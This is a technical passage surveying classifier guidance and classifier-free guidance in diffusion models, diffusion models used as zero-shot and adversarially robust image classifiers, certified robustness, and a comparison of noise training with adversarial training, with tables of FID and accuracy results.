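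Chao and colleagues found that scaling up the classifier's gradient on their two crescents raised its average error from 0.19 to 2.73 for one class. Precision, the share of generated points that fall where real ones lie, rose from 0.94 to 0.95. Recall, the share of real points that the generated ones cover, fell from 1.00 to 0.97.

### Guidance with a noise-trained classifier

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, applied classifier guidance to ImageNet. Their classifier had the same structure as the first half of the denoiser, which shrinks the image. They trained it with cross-entropy on images noised over the same range of levels as the diffusion model's, using random crops to reduce overfitting.

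At scale 1, with a diffusion model that had no access to labels, the classifier gave the finished images a probability of about 50% for the intended class, but the images did not look like that class. At scale 10, the probabilities rose to nearly 100% and the images were much more recognisable. The table gives results at 256×256 pixels. FID is the Fréchet Inception Distance, and a conditional diffusion model receives the class label as an input.

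| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | none | 26.21 | 39.7 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 33.03 | 32.9 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Unconditional | 10 | 12.00 | 95.4 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Conditional | none | 10.94 | 101.0 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 1 | 4.59 | 186.7 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Conditional | 10 | 9.11 | 283.9 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

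The unconditional model's result at scale 1 is the most direct test of the gradient. If the scores and gradients were exact, guiding at scale 1 towards each class in its natural proportion would give the same overall distribution of images as sampling without guidance, and the FID would not change. Instead it rose from 26.2 to 33.0. The diffusion model's own score was also inaccurate, so the classifier may not be the only cause. But the classifier assigned the class a probability of 50% for images that do not resemble it, which suggests that the gradient raised the classifier's confidence partly through changes a person would not recognise.

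The rescaling that helped also differed between experiments, so the gradient was not just too weak by a constant factor. On CIFAR-10, Chao and colleagues got a better FID by halving the gradient of a classifier trained with cross-entropy, while on ImageNet the unconditional model did better with ten times the gradient.

The rows for the conditional model measure the effect of sharpening, because a conditional model already estimates the class-conditional score and needs no guidance for exact sampling. Adding the gradient at scale 1 is equivalent in theory to using scale 2 on an unconditional model. The improvement in FID from 10.94 to 4.59 shows that moderate sharpening compensates for errors in the diffusion model, but not that the classifier's gradient is accurate. The sharpening also makes the images less varied.

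### Adding adversarial training

Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, asked whether a classifier with better-aligned gradients would guide better. They kept the architecture of Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier but trained it from scratch on images with both Gaussian noise and an adversarial perturbation. For each image, they drew a noise level, added the noise, and then attacked the noisy image with up to seven gradient steps. The perturbation could have a length of at most 0.5. On the same scale, the strongest noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each pixel value and a total length of about 222. The attack stopped as soon as the classifier made a mistake, because full attacks on very noisy images could overwhelm the classifier at the start of training.

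They then used each classifier to guide Dhariwal and Nichol's conditional diffusion model for 128×128 images. They used the best guidance scale for each, which was 0.5 for the original classifier and 1 for the adversarially trained one.

| | No guidance | Classifier trained on noise | Classifier trained on noise and attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
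| Recall | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The improvement in FID is small, and recall fell, but that comparison used different scales for the two classifiers. At scale 1, the adversarially trained classifier had both higher precision (0.82 against 0.80) and higher recall (0.56 against 0.53), and it was also ahead on both at scales 2 and 4. This suggests that it did more than move the results further along the same trade-off between precision and recall. On CIFAR-10 there was hardly any difference. The best FID was 7.58 with the adversarially trained classifier, 7.62 with the other and 7.67 without guidance.

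Kawar and colleagues also showed people 200 pairs of generated ImageNet pictures, with the same class and random seed within each pair. Participants chose the picture that was more realistic and better matched the class name. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the adversarially trained classifier, 32.4% favoured the original, and the rest expressed no preference. Among participants who took a side, the majority preferred the adversarially trained classifier's picture in 61.5% of pairs and the original's in 31.5%. These preferences are better evidence than the FID, which is computed with a classifier and could reward changes that people do not notice.

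In theory, noise training should have worked better than adversarial training, because its optimum is the exact posterior, whose gradient is the correct difference of scores. Adversarial training generally has a different optimum, because the attack moves noisy images away from the positions that the posterior describes. If the original classifier had reached its optimum, adversarial training could only have made the gradient less accurate. The result therefore suggests that a network trained with noise on a finite set of photographs falls well short of the ideal gradient, and that adversarial training removes some of the error. The measured errors on the crescents and the failure at scale 1 on ImageNet support this interpretation. The evidence is not conclusive, because a conditional diffusion model needs no guidance for exact sampling. A classifier could produce better pictures here because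 its gradient sharpens in a more useful way, even if it is a worse estimate of the posterior's gradient.

The improvement is better explained by adversarial training limiting fine ripples in the classifier's probabilities, which affect guidance but barely raise cross-entropy. This training penalises a classifier whose loss rises a lot within a distance of 0.5, so it limits large ripples but can leave very shallow ones. Kawar and colleagues instead argued that cross-entropy leaves the guidance gradient undetermined, because adding the same function to every logit does not change the loss. But guidance uses the gradient of the log-probability, in which that function cancels. The function also cancels in the loss that the attack maximises, so adversarial training would not determine it either.

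### The same difference without a classifier

A conditional and an unconditional denoiser together contain everything the ideal classifier's gradient contains. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, therefore took the difference directly from a diffusion model. Their guided estimate of the clean image is

D̂ = D_σ(x) + s( D_σ(x,y) − D_σ(x) ).

This is the formula from the guided step, with the ideal classifier's gradient written as a difference of denoisers. At s = 1 it gives the conditional denoiser, and at larger s it extrapolates beyond that denoiser. In the two-value example at x = 0.2, scale 2 gives 0.664 + 2 × 0.336, or about 1.34, which is outside the range of the clean data. Ho and Salimans noticed saturated colours in strongly guided images, and such overshooting is a plausible cause.

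Ho and Salimans trained one network to denoise both with and without a label by replacing the label with a blank for a random share of the training images. Shares of 10% and 20% worked about equally well, and 50% was worse.

Ho and Salimans worried that classifier guidance might improve the FID and Inception Score by fooling the network that computes them, since both scores depend on a classifier and adding a classifier's gradient at every step resembles an adversarial attack. Their method, classifier-free guidance, uses no classifier gradient but has much the same effect on the scores. On 128×128 ImageNet, with 256 steps, the FID improved from 7.27 at scale 1 to 2.43 at scale 1.3, compared with 2.97 for Dhariwal and Nichol's guided model. At scale 5 the FID worsened to 21.5, while the Inception Score rose from 82 at scale 1 to 421. Each step runs the denoiser twice, however. With 128 steps,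 which take about as many denoiser runs as Dhariwal and Nichol used, the best FID was 3.02.

This shows that guidance can raise the scores without attacking a classifier, but a classifier's gradient may still raise them partly through an attack. The learned difference is generally not the exact gradient of any classifier, because an unrestricted network's output need not be the gradient of a function.

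According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), classifier-free guidance gives much better images in practice because a classifier can ignore most of its input and still predict the label, while a conditional density has to account for the whole image. This explanation can only concern training, because for ideal networks the classifier's gradient and the difference between the conditional and unconditional denoisers are the same vector, so they ignore the same parts of the image. In training, only the denoiser's loss penalises errors that hardly affect the predicted label.

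### Ordinary classifiers and the denoised image

Training a noise-conditional classifier is expensive. It takes more than 200 hours of GPU time for 128×128 ImageNet, according to Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*. It would be cheaper to guide with one of the many classifiers already trained on clean photographs, but these perform badly on noisy input. *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (2023) gets around this by giving the classifier the denoised image. The guidance gradient becomes

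∇ log f_y( D_σ(x) ),

where f_y is the ordinary classifier's probability for class y. The same method works with any differentiable measure of what the image should contain. *GUIDE* (2024) uses the formula to steer a diffusion model with a classifier trained only on clean images.

The gradient with respect to the noisy image x passes through the denoiser's Jacobian, which filters out directions in which photographs hardly vary. Some methods skip this filter by differentiating with respect to the denoised image instead. Neither gradient equals the gradient of the noisy posterior, even for a perfect classifier, because classifying the average clean image differs from averaging the classifications of the possible clean images.

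Ma and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet, which had never trained on noise, to guide Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model. They computed FID from 10,000 images, so their figures are not comparable with those above, which use 50,000. The FID was 8.61 when the ResNet received the noisy image and improved to 7.17 when it received the denoised image. The second result is also better than the 8.27 from Dhariwal and Nichol's own noise-conditional classifier, which was trained for this purpose.

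Ma and colleagues attribute this to calibration, the agreement between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. The noise-conditional classifier was better calibrated in the last 50 of 250 steps, when little noise is left, and the ResNet was better calibrated before that. Using the ResNet for the first 200 steps and the noise-conditional classifier for the rest improved the FID to 6.94. They measured calibration on partly generated images, which may differ from photographs with noise added, so a classifier could approximate the class posterior for noisy photographs well and still be poorly calibrated on a sampler's imperfect images.

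Replacing the ResNet's activation functions with smooth ones, without retraining, also lowered the FID from 7.17 to 6.61. Further changes to the direction and timing of guidance lowered it to 5.19. Repeating each step up to three times, as universal guidance allows, had almost no effect.

One of the changes to the direction is hard to justify from the identity. The gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of the target logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. This gradient shrinks during sampling as the classifier becomes certain, as an ideal classifier's gradient should. Ma and colleagues counteracted the shrinkage by changing the relative weights of the two terms, which brings in the component common to all logits that cross-entropy leaves undetermined. The better images suggest, as did the choice of logits in the 2019 image-synthesis experiment, that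 this component contains some useful information about images.

Guidance with ordinary classifiers weakens when the classifier becomes certain too early. The gradient of log f_y is (1 − f_y) times the gradient of the log-odds, so at a confidence of 0.999 it is only a thousandth of the log-odds gradient. *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025) found that the most confident quarter of samples kept near-perfect confidence through most of the sampling process, which made guidance less effective. An ideal classifier would rarely be so confident early in sampling, because noise still hides most of the image.

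Guidance can also fail because the classifier's gradients are unstable. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) compared classifiers trained with and without noise on two datasets of faces and one of sports balls. Those trained without noise lost much of their accuracy on noisy images, and their guidance gradients were unstable. Augustin and colleagues found, in work on counterfactual images, that the gradients of such classifiers can be meaningless even at the denoised image.

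### Guidance in 2025 and 2026

Classifier-free guidance has become a popular alternative, but it needs a diffusion model trained with the relevant labels, whereas a separate classifier can add a new condition to an existing model. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) describes three approaches: noise-conditional classifiers, classifier-free guidance, and ordinary classifiers used without retraining. Noise-conditional classifiers remain in use. *Uni-Classifier* (2026) builds on Stable Diffusion, an image generator that denoises a compressed representation instead of pixels, and describes guidance by a classifier trained on noisy versions of that representation.

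Theory now supports the preference for smooth classifiers. Sahu and colleagues, who used ripples to show that low cross-entropy does not guarantee an accurate gradient, also compared ripples of different heights that diverged equally from the true probabilities. The gradient error differed greatly and was smallest for the ripples whose slope shrank as they became finer. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor criterion for choosing a guidance classifier.

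They also worked out how the gradient error affects the generated images. At scale 1, if the classifier is as smooth as the true posterior, the divergence between the target distribution and the sampler's output is at most of order dε, ignoring logarithms and errors from the diffusion model. Here ε² is the classifier's divergence from the true label probabilities, and ε is averaged over the steps. For scales above 1, they compared the sampler with an ideal guided sampler rather than with sharpened data, because even an ideal guided sampler's output is distributed differently from the sharpened data.

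The bound for larger scales s weakens very quickly as s grows. It multiplies the squared gradient error by s² and divides it by the class's share of the data raised to the power s. For one of 1,000 equally common classes, the combined factor is 1,000 at scale 1 and 10³² at scale 10. Dhariwal and Nichol's unconditional model began to produce recognisable classes at scale 10.

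## Diffusion models used as classifiers

Guidance uses a classifier to steer a diffusion model toward a class. One can also go the other way and classify photographs with a class-conditional diffusion model, without a separate classifier or any further training. For a clean image x₀, the method works as follows:

1. Choose a noise level σ and add noise ε of that level to the image.
2. Run the denoiser on the noisy image once for each label y, to get D_σ(x₀ + ε, y).
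3. Compute the squared error ‖D_σ(x₀ + ε, y) − x₀‖² for each label.
4. Repeat this at many noise levels, multiply each error by a weight that depends on the level, and add up the results for each label.
5. Choose the label with the smallest total.

A denoiser given the label "truck" fills in truck features where noise has hidden the picture. If the photograph shows a dog, these features are errors, so "truck" gets a larger total error than "dog". If the classes are equally common, exponentiating the negative of each label's total error and dividing by the sum of these exponentials over all labels gives class probabilities.

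Many diffusion networks predict the noise instead of the clean image. If the noise is rescaled to standard deviation 1, the squared error in predicting it is the error above divided by σ², so only the weight on each noise level changes.

### A lower bound on the likelihood

The usual justification, which Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, give, is that the total approximates −log p(x₀|y). A diffusion model generates x₀ through a chain of noisier images x_T, …, x₁, and computing p(x₀|y) exactly would mean integrating over every possible chain. Jensen's inequality replaces the integral with an average:

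log p(x₀|y) ≥ E[ log( p(x₀, x₁, …, x_T | y) / q(x₁, …, x_T | x₀) ) ],

where q is the distribution of the chain that results from adding noise to x₀, and the average is over that chain. The right-hand side is called the *variational lower bound*.

The bound splits into one term per step. Each term compares the Gaussian from which the model draws the next, less noisy image with the Gaussian it would use if it knew x₀. Both have the same variance, so their Kullback–Leibler divergence depends only on the distance between their means, which is proportional to the denoiser's error. Filling in the constants gives

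log p(x₀|y) ≥ C − Σ_t ½(1/σ_{t−1}² − 1/σ_t²) E‖D_{σ_t}(x_t, y) − x₀‖²,

where σ_{t−1} is the next lower noise level. C is the same for every label, apart from a typically small term for the last step to the clean image, which Li and colleagues drop.

Classification depends on differences between log-likelihoods, but subtracting one lower bound from another does not give a bound on the difference. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, therefore assume that the gap between each log-likelihood and its bound is close to zero. Assuming that the gap is the same for every label would be enough, because equal gaps cancel in the subtraction.

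### The likelihood as an integral of denoising errors

For an ideal denoiser there is an exact formula. Let γ = 1/σ², and let e(γ) be the ideal denoiser's expected squared error on noisy copies of x₀. Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Diffusion*, showed that

−log p(x₀) = (d/2) log(2πe) − ½ ∫₀^∞ ( d/(1 + γ) − e(γ) ) dγ.

The term d/(1 + γ) is the average error for Gaussian data with variance 1. Including it makes the integral converge, since the integral of e(γ) alone usually diverges.

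The reason is easier to see for data with discrete values, such as digital pixels. *ItDPDM* (2025) gives the key relation: as γ grows, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the noisy data from the noisy copies of x₀ grows at the rate ½e(γ). At γ = 0 the noise hides everything and the divergence is zero. As the noise vanishes, the divergence approaches −log P(x₀), where P(x₀) is the probability of x₀, because only a share P(x₀) of the data remains near x₀. Therefore

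−log P(x₀) = ½ ∫₀^∞ e(γ) dγ.

So images that are harder to denoise are less probable. In the example with clean values +1 and −1, the integral is log 2, about 0.69, for either value. *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* (2023) derives the continuous version in the same way, by comparing the data with a Gaussian.

Applying the formula to two classes a and b and subtracting removes the Gaussian term:

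log p(x₀|a) − log p(x₀|b) = ½ ∫₀^∞ ( e_b(γ) − e_a(γ) ) dγ.

The weights in the variational bound are half the change in γ between neighbouring noise levels, so the bound is a discrete version of this integral.

In practice, the sum stops at some lowest noise level σ. This also avoids the problem that clean photographs may have no density. By the relation above, the total for class y then equals the divergence at that level, which is

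−E[ log p_σ(x₀ + ε | y) ] + constant.

An ideal diffusion classifier computes each class's log-density at the lowest noise level it uses, averaged over noisy copies of the image. If the classes are equally common, its log-odds equal those of the best classifier trained at that noise level, averaged over the same copies.

Suppose each class in the two-value example contains one value and the input is 0.2. The class denoisers always return +1 and −1, so their squared errors are 0.64 and 1.44 at every noise level. Stopping at σ = 0.5 means integrating from γ = 0 to γ = 4, which gives log-odds of ½ × 0.8 × 4 = 1.6, or a probability of 83% for +1. The noisy posterior gave the same value.

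### Weights and cost

Li and colleagues classified ImageNet photographs with DiT, a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet with its class labels. Accuracy was 79.1% when they weighted the noise-prediction errors equally across noise levels, and 74.0% when they used the exact variational bound, which gives more weight to low noise. When they used a single noise level to classify pets with another diffusion model, accuracy was highest at an intermediate level.

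The way conditional denoisers are trained could explain this. Training pairs noisy dog images only with the label "dog". Under strong noise, dogs and trucks can look alike, so the training examples for "truck" also cover noisy dogs. Under weak noise, the two remain distinct, so training doesn't determine the output for a slightly noisy dog with the label "truck". The ideal denoiser would return a truck and make a large error, but a trained network may just remove the noise from the dog image.

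Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, first learned the weights from labelled CIFAR-100 images. Because learning them requires labels, they then replaced them with a simple function of similar shape and used it on the other data sets. They note that monotonic weights still correspond to a likelihood bound, but for images altered by simple data augmentation. This follows from the identity, because if the weights grow with the noise level relative to those in the bound, the total becomes a mixture of averaged log-densities at several noise levels.

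The number of network runs needed to classify an image is the number of classes times the number of noisy copies per class. For DiT, Li and colleagues used 250 copies per class, or 250,000 runs for one ImageNet photograph.

Li and colleagues reduce the computation in two ways. They use the same noise draws for every label, because errors vary widely between draws but the difference in error between two labels on the same draw is much more stable. They also drop unlikely labels early. For a data set of 37 pet breeds, they tried each label 25 times, kept the best five and tried those another 225 times. This reduces the number of network runs per image from 9,250 to 2,050, which take 18 seconds on one graphics card. Classifying an ImageNet photograph, which has 1,000 possible labels, still took about 1,000 seconds.

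*A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Zero-Shot Generative Classification* (2024) reduces classification time to 0.03 seconds by combining a text-to-image diffusion model with DINOv2 features and Gaussians, and reports 71.4% accuracy on ImageNet, up from 61.4%. At that speed, the method cannot be running a denoiser for every label, so its output is no longer linked to the score function.

### Accuracy without labelled training images

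A text-to-image model takes a description instead of a class label, so it can classify images into categories for which it had no labelled training set. This is called *zero-shot* classification. Li and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion 2.0, using descriptions built from class names. The table compares its percentage accuracy with that of two versions of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

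| Data set | Stable Diffusion | CLIP with a ResNet-50 | OpenCLIP with a large transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.5 | 75.6 | 97.3 |
| Pets | 87.3 | 85.4 | 94.6 |
| Food | 77.7 | 81.1 | 92.7 |
| Aircraft | 26.4 | 19.3 | 42.3 |
| ImageNet | 61.4 | 58.2 | 76.8 |
| ObjectNet | 43.4 | 40.0 | 69.2 |

The models were trained on different data, so the comparison reflects differences in data as well as method. Stable Diffusion's developers removed low-resolution and unattractive pictures from its training set, and only 3.4% of ImageNet's test photographs would have passed their filters.

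Stable Diffusion did better than OpenCLIP and a transformer version of CLIP at matching pictures to captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "a mug in some grass" and "some grass in a mug". It scored 38.5%, compared with 33.0% for OpenCLIP, 25% for chance and 89.5% for people. Stable Diffusion uses OpenCLIP's text encoder, so its advantage must come from how it relates the text to the image.

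DiT and the networks it was compared with had all trained only on ImageNet. DiT scored 79.1% on ImageNet, above a ResNet-101 (77.7%) but below the best transformer (81.2%). On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies, DiT scored 30.2% and the best transformer 20.8%. Li and colleagues caution that this set may favour any classifier whose errors differ from a ResNet's, and DiT had no such advantage on two other sets of unusual photographs.

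A diffusion model can generate good images and still classify poorly. To save time, Chen and colleagues modified a CIFAR-10 diffusion network to produce the denoised images for all ten labels in one run. The modified network almost matched the original's training loss and image quality, but its accuracy was only about 60% because its outputs for different labels were nearly identical. The differences between labels' outputs make up so little of the denoising loss that errors in them barely change it. Training the modified network to imitate the original's output for every label fixed the problem.

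### Shape and texture

People usually recognise objects by shape, while ordinary ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture. A standard test uses pictures that combine the two, such as a dog's outline filled with a pattern of clocks. *Shape bias* is the share classified by shape, among the pictures classified by either shape or texture. Jaini and colleagues, in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (2023), measured a shape bias of 99% for the diffusion model Imagen and 93% for Stable Diffusion. People averaged 96%, with a range of 92% to 99%. The generative classifiers' errors also matched human errors more closely than those of any earlier model, and their accuracy on distorted images was close to that of people.

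The preference for shape may come from the noise, which hides fine texture before large outlines, rather than from learning the density of images. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) cites supporting evidence from Wolff and colleagues (2026), who found that blurring the input of an ordinary classifier partly reproduces the shape bias and the agreement with people. It also cites a 2024 study in which diffusion models that work on compressed images matched human judgements of which object is the odd one out no better than standard ImageNet classifiers did.

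### The gradient and the difference between class scores

The truncated integral gives the ideal gradient directly. The log-odds between classes a and b are the averaged difference of their log-densities at the lowest noise level σ, so their gradient is

E[ D_σ(x₀ + ε, a) − D_σ(x₀ + ε, b) ]/σ².

This gradient is the difference between two class scores, averaged over noise. Kaur and colleagues averaged the logits of a noise-trained network and followed the gradient of that average, which has the same form if we assume an ideal network and ignore the component common to all logits. The lowest noise level matters a great deal because it determines how far the noisy copies lie from the image and how steep the gradient can be.

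This cancellation of the higher levels requires an ideal denoiser and the weights from the bound. For any network, Chen and colleagues derived the gradient at a single noise level. Let n be the noise rescaled to standard deviation 1, and n̂_y the network's prediction of it given label y. The gradient of the expected squared error is then

(1/σ) E[ n ‖n̂_y − n‖² ] + (2/σ) E[ n̂_y − n ].

The first term is a weighted average of the noise, and moving against it takes the image away from noisy copies with large errors. Subtracting these gradients for two classes turns the second term into a multiple of the average difference between the two denoised images. Chen and colleagues used the formula only for analysis and concluded that reducing the error moves an image toward more probable images.

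These experiments used gradients to attack the classifier and did not test whether people recognise the resulting changes as features of the target class. Classifier-free guidance provides indirect evidence that they would, since it follows the same kind of difference between denoisers and produces images of recognisable classes. But a guided sampler also denoises the image at every step, which keeps it realistic even if some of the changes made by guidance are meaningless. Following a diffusion classifier's gradient from a clean photograph would be a harder test.

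### Robustness to attacks

Chen and colleagues attacked diffusion classifiers on 512 CIFAR-10 test images. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, or the whole image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5. They also tried an attack that shifts pixels to distort the image's geometry.

Their full method adjusts the input before classifying it. It takes five gradient steps to lower the error of a denoiser that is given no label, keeping every pixel within 8/255 of its original value. They call this adjustment likelihood maximisation, because lowering the denoising error raises a lower bound on log p(x). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

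| Classifier | No attack | Pixel change up to 8/255 | Length up to 0.5 | Geometric distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6 | 35.9 | 77.0 | 93.6 |
| With likelihood maximisation | 89.9 | 75.7 | 82.0 | 89.5 |
| Adversarially trained against pixel changes | 93.4 | 70.9 | 69.7 | 2.9 |
| Adversarially trained against changes in length | 95.9 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 5.1 |

The adversarially trained networks are robust mainly to the kind of attack they were trained on. Diffusion classifiers aren't trained on attacks, so their training doesn't favour any kind. The pixel limit is also the harder of the first two tests, because a change of 8/255 in every pixel value has length 1.74.

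Defences that use random noise often seem robust only because the attacker's gradients are poor. Chen and colleagues computed the diffusion classifier's gradient directly and passed it to AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Repeated gradient estimates were almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.98, so the randomness did not hide the direction of attack.

Differentiating through likelihood maximisation requires second derivatives, which took too much memory for five steps. The attack therefore ran those steps normally but computed the gradient as if they left the image unchanged. With one step, the exact gradient fit in memory, and accuracy was 69.5% with it and 69.9% with the approximation. This is good evidence for the approximation, but the difference could be larger with five steps. The result for geometric distortion calls for more caution because the attack did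 not lower the diffusion classifier's accuracy at all, so it may not have been effective against this kind of model.

### Certificates

*Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on how fast a diffusion classifier's output can change with its input, which attacks cannot establish. Because a diffusion classifier already averages over Gaussian noise, the gradient of that average can be written without differentiating the network, as with a smoothed classifier. If the denoiser's outputs stay between 0 and 1, which clipping ensures, the mean squared error per pixel at noise level σ changes at a rate of at most about √(2/π)/σ. A weighted sum of these bounds over noise levels gives a Lipschitz constant for the whole classifier.

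Dividing the gap between the top two classes by twice this constant gives a certified radius. For the classifier tested, this radius can never exceed 0.39 and averaged only 0.156, because the argument assumes the steepest possible slope all the way to the decision boundary.

Randomized smoothing gives larger radii, but it needs a base classifier that can label noisy images. Chen and colleagues built two such classifiers from the same diffusion model. For an image x_τ that already has noise level τ, the exact version bounds log p(x_τ|y) with a sum over higher noise levels only. The approximate version denoises x_τ once without a label and uses the output in place of the unknown clean image. It then adds more noise to x_τ, denoises the result under each label, and measures how far each output is from the first one. The approximate version worked better, which they explain by showing that it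 behaves like an average of many exact classifiers.

The table compares its certified accuracy, in per cent, with that of DensePure, which samples many denoised images for each noisy copy and labels them with an ordinary classifier.

| Radius | CIFAR-10, DensePure | CIFAR-10, diffusion classifier | ImageNet at 64×64, DensePure | ImageNet at 64×64, diffusion classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 76.6 | 82.2 | 35.4 | 46.3 |
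| 0.5 | 64.6 | 70.7 | 29.3 | 38.3 |
| 0.75 | 50.4 | 54.5 | 26.0 | 35.2 |
| 1 | 37.4 | 38.2 | 18.6 | 32.8 |

For CIFAR-10, DensePure's classifier used extra training data, while the diffusion classifier used none. For ImageNet, DensePure used a small classifier without extra data, so a better classifier might narrow the gap. The diffusion classifier also used fewer noisy copies, which makes its certificates more conservative. Even so, each CIFAR-10 image took about 100 million network runs, because each of its 10,000 noisy copies was tested at 1,000 noise levels for each of ten labels.

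Fully denoising the image and then applying an ordinary diffusion classifier gave an accuracy of only 68.8% at radius 0.25 and 25.6% at radius 1. This agrees with the earlier argument that classifying a denoised image differs from computing the posterior for the noisy one.

### Does the robustness come from the score or from the averaging?

The Lipschitz proof limits how fast the errors can change using only averaging and bounded outputs, so it would hold even for a network with random weights. But such a network's errors would be almost the same for every label, so it would have no useful certified radius. Training has to make the errors differ between labels.

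Two experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that neither averaging over noise nor having a useful score is enough by itself. In one, they kept the averaged denoising errors but trained the network with cross-entropy, so that the correct label would have the smallest error. Test accuracy was 82.5%, but accuracy under attack was zero, and the images the network generated looked like noise. The classifier still averaged over noise, but the network no longer contained a useful score.

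In the other, they attacked an earlier classifier called SBGC, which also uses a learned score. It computes log p(x|y) by integrating along a path from the image to pure noise instead of averaging denoising errors. It labelled 95.0% of clean images correctly and none of the attacked ones. An ideal score would give nearly the right likelihood by either method, so the failure must come from errors in the learned score.

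Averaging probably helps because it gives the network inputs similar to its training data. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has length 28, so a noisy copy of an attacked image closely resembles the noisy images used in training. SBGC's path starts at the attacked image without fresh noise, where the learned score may be very inaccurate. An ordinary diffusion classifier has the same weakness at very low noise levels, which could explain why its accuracy falls to 36% under the larger pixel changes.

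Using fewer noise levels hardly changed accuracy on clean images but greatly reduced it under attack. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a poorer estimate of the likelihood, but fewer levels mean less averaging, which could also explain the result.

With their likelihood maximisation in front of an ordinary classifier, accuracy under pixel changes was 71.7% when each step used one random noise level and 2.3% when each step averaged over all levels. In front of a diffusion classifier, accuracy was 80.1% with one random level and 73.2% with averaging. The ordinary classifier's robustness therefore depended almost entirely on the random steps, while the diffusion classifier was robust with either version.

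Chen and colleagues also tested the exactly optimal denoiser and found 100% accuracy under attack. They defined the optimum over a set that included the test images, so the classifier could compare each attacked photograph with the original, which is much closer to it than any photograph of another class. The result confirms that the method is robust when the density is right, but it does not show that a better diffusion model would learn such a density from training images alone.

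### Networks that classify and denoise at once

A diffusion classifier must run its network many times because the network outputs denoised images rather than likelihoods. In *Classification-Denoising Networks*, Thiry and Guth (2024) instead train one network to output the log of the joint density of noisy images and labels. Comparing its outputs across labels gives class probabilities in a single run. Summing the joint density over labels gives the density of noisy images, p_σ(x). The gradient of its logarithm is the score, which gives a denoiser through Tweedie's formula. The training loss combines cross-entropy with denoising score matching over many noise levels.

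In this design, the posterior-gradient identity holds for the trained network itself, because both denoisers are by definition gradients of its outputs. As Thiry and Guth point out, an adversarial gradient is exactly a difference between two of the network's denoisers. The design also prevents adding the same function of x to every logit freely, because that would change the score and raise the denoising loss. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the network's accuracy and denoising were competitive with those of standard networks, and it was more robust to adversarial attacks than an ordinary classifier.

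Training one network to both denoise and classify does not guarantee robustness. Chen and colleagues tested HybViT, which learns both tasks but takes its answer directly from the classification output. Its accuracy was 95.9% on clean images and zero under attack. The two tasks can share weights and still have unrelated gradients if the denoising loss does not constrain the gradient of the class probabilities.

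A *joint energy-based model* also uses one set of logits both to classify images and to model their density, but it is not trained by denoising. The sum of its exponentiated logits serves as an unnormalised density of images. Training raises this density at real images and lowers it at images the model generates. In the ideal case, each logit is log p(x, y) plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to x is the class-conditional score. Chen and colleagues measured 8.2% accuracy for such a model under pixel changes of up to 8/255, and 26.4% under changes of length 0.5.

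Chang Ortega and colleagues used these models to isolate the effect of the training goal, because most generative classifiers also differ from ordinary ones in architecture and data. They trained 11 versions of the same network, from one that learned only p(y|x) to one that learned only p(x), and compared them with people on six tests. The tests covered perceived similarity, gloss, uncertainty about ambiguous pictures, errors on distorted images, shape bias and the image regions used for recognition. On every test, the network closest to people was one that had learned both, often with about equal weight on each.

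The network followed shape over texture more often, without retraining, when test images were first moved along the gradient of the model's log-density with a little random noise added. The log-density gradient therefore affects features that matter to people, but the test measured the network's answers, not whether people saw a meaningful change in the images.

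## Gaussian noise and adversarial training compared

Kaur and colleagues took their images as support for the conjecture that perceptually aligned gradients are a general property of robust classifiers, but they did not establish the cause. Gaussian noise and adversarial training may share one mechanism, in which both make a classifier insensitive to changes that lead off the data manifold, so that mostly recognisable changes remain in its gradient. Alternatively, two different mechanisms could produce similar results. The optimum of noise training is the posterior for blurred data, whose gradient is a difference of scores, while adversarial training minimises a worst-case loss that generally has a different optimum. The mechanisms could also partly overlap, with both methods removing many of the same fragile directions but differing in what they leave.

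### Two Gaussian classes

For two Gaussian classes, one can solve both training problems exactly. None of the papers cited contains this calculation.

Let the classes be equally common, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. Gaussian noise leaves the means where they are and raises the covariance to Σ + σ²I. The log-odds between the classes are then 2wᵀx, with

w = (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹μ.

The gradient of the log-odds is 2w at every image, so the weights w are also the classifier's input gradient, up to scale.

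Now suppose the trainer fits a linear classifier against attacks of Euclidean length up to r. The most harmful attack moves every image of the first class by r against w, and every image of the other class by r along w. This shifts each class mean by r toward the decision boundary and leaves the covariance alone. At the optimum, the weights are therefore proportional to

Σ⁻¹( μ − r w/‖w‖ ).

Collecting the terms that contain w gives

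w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ, where r = λ‖(Σ + λI)⁻¹μ‖.

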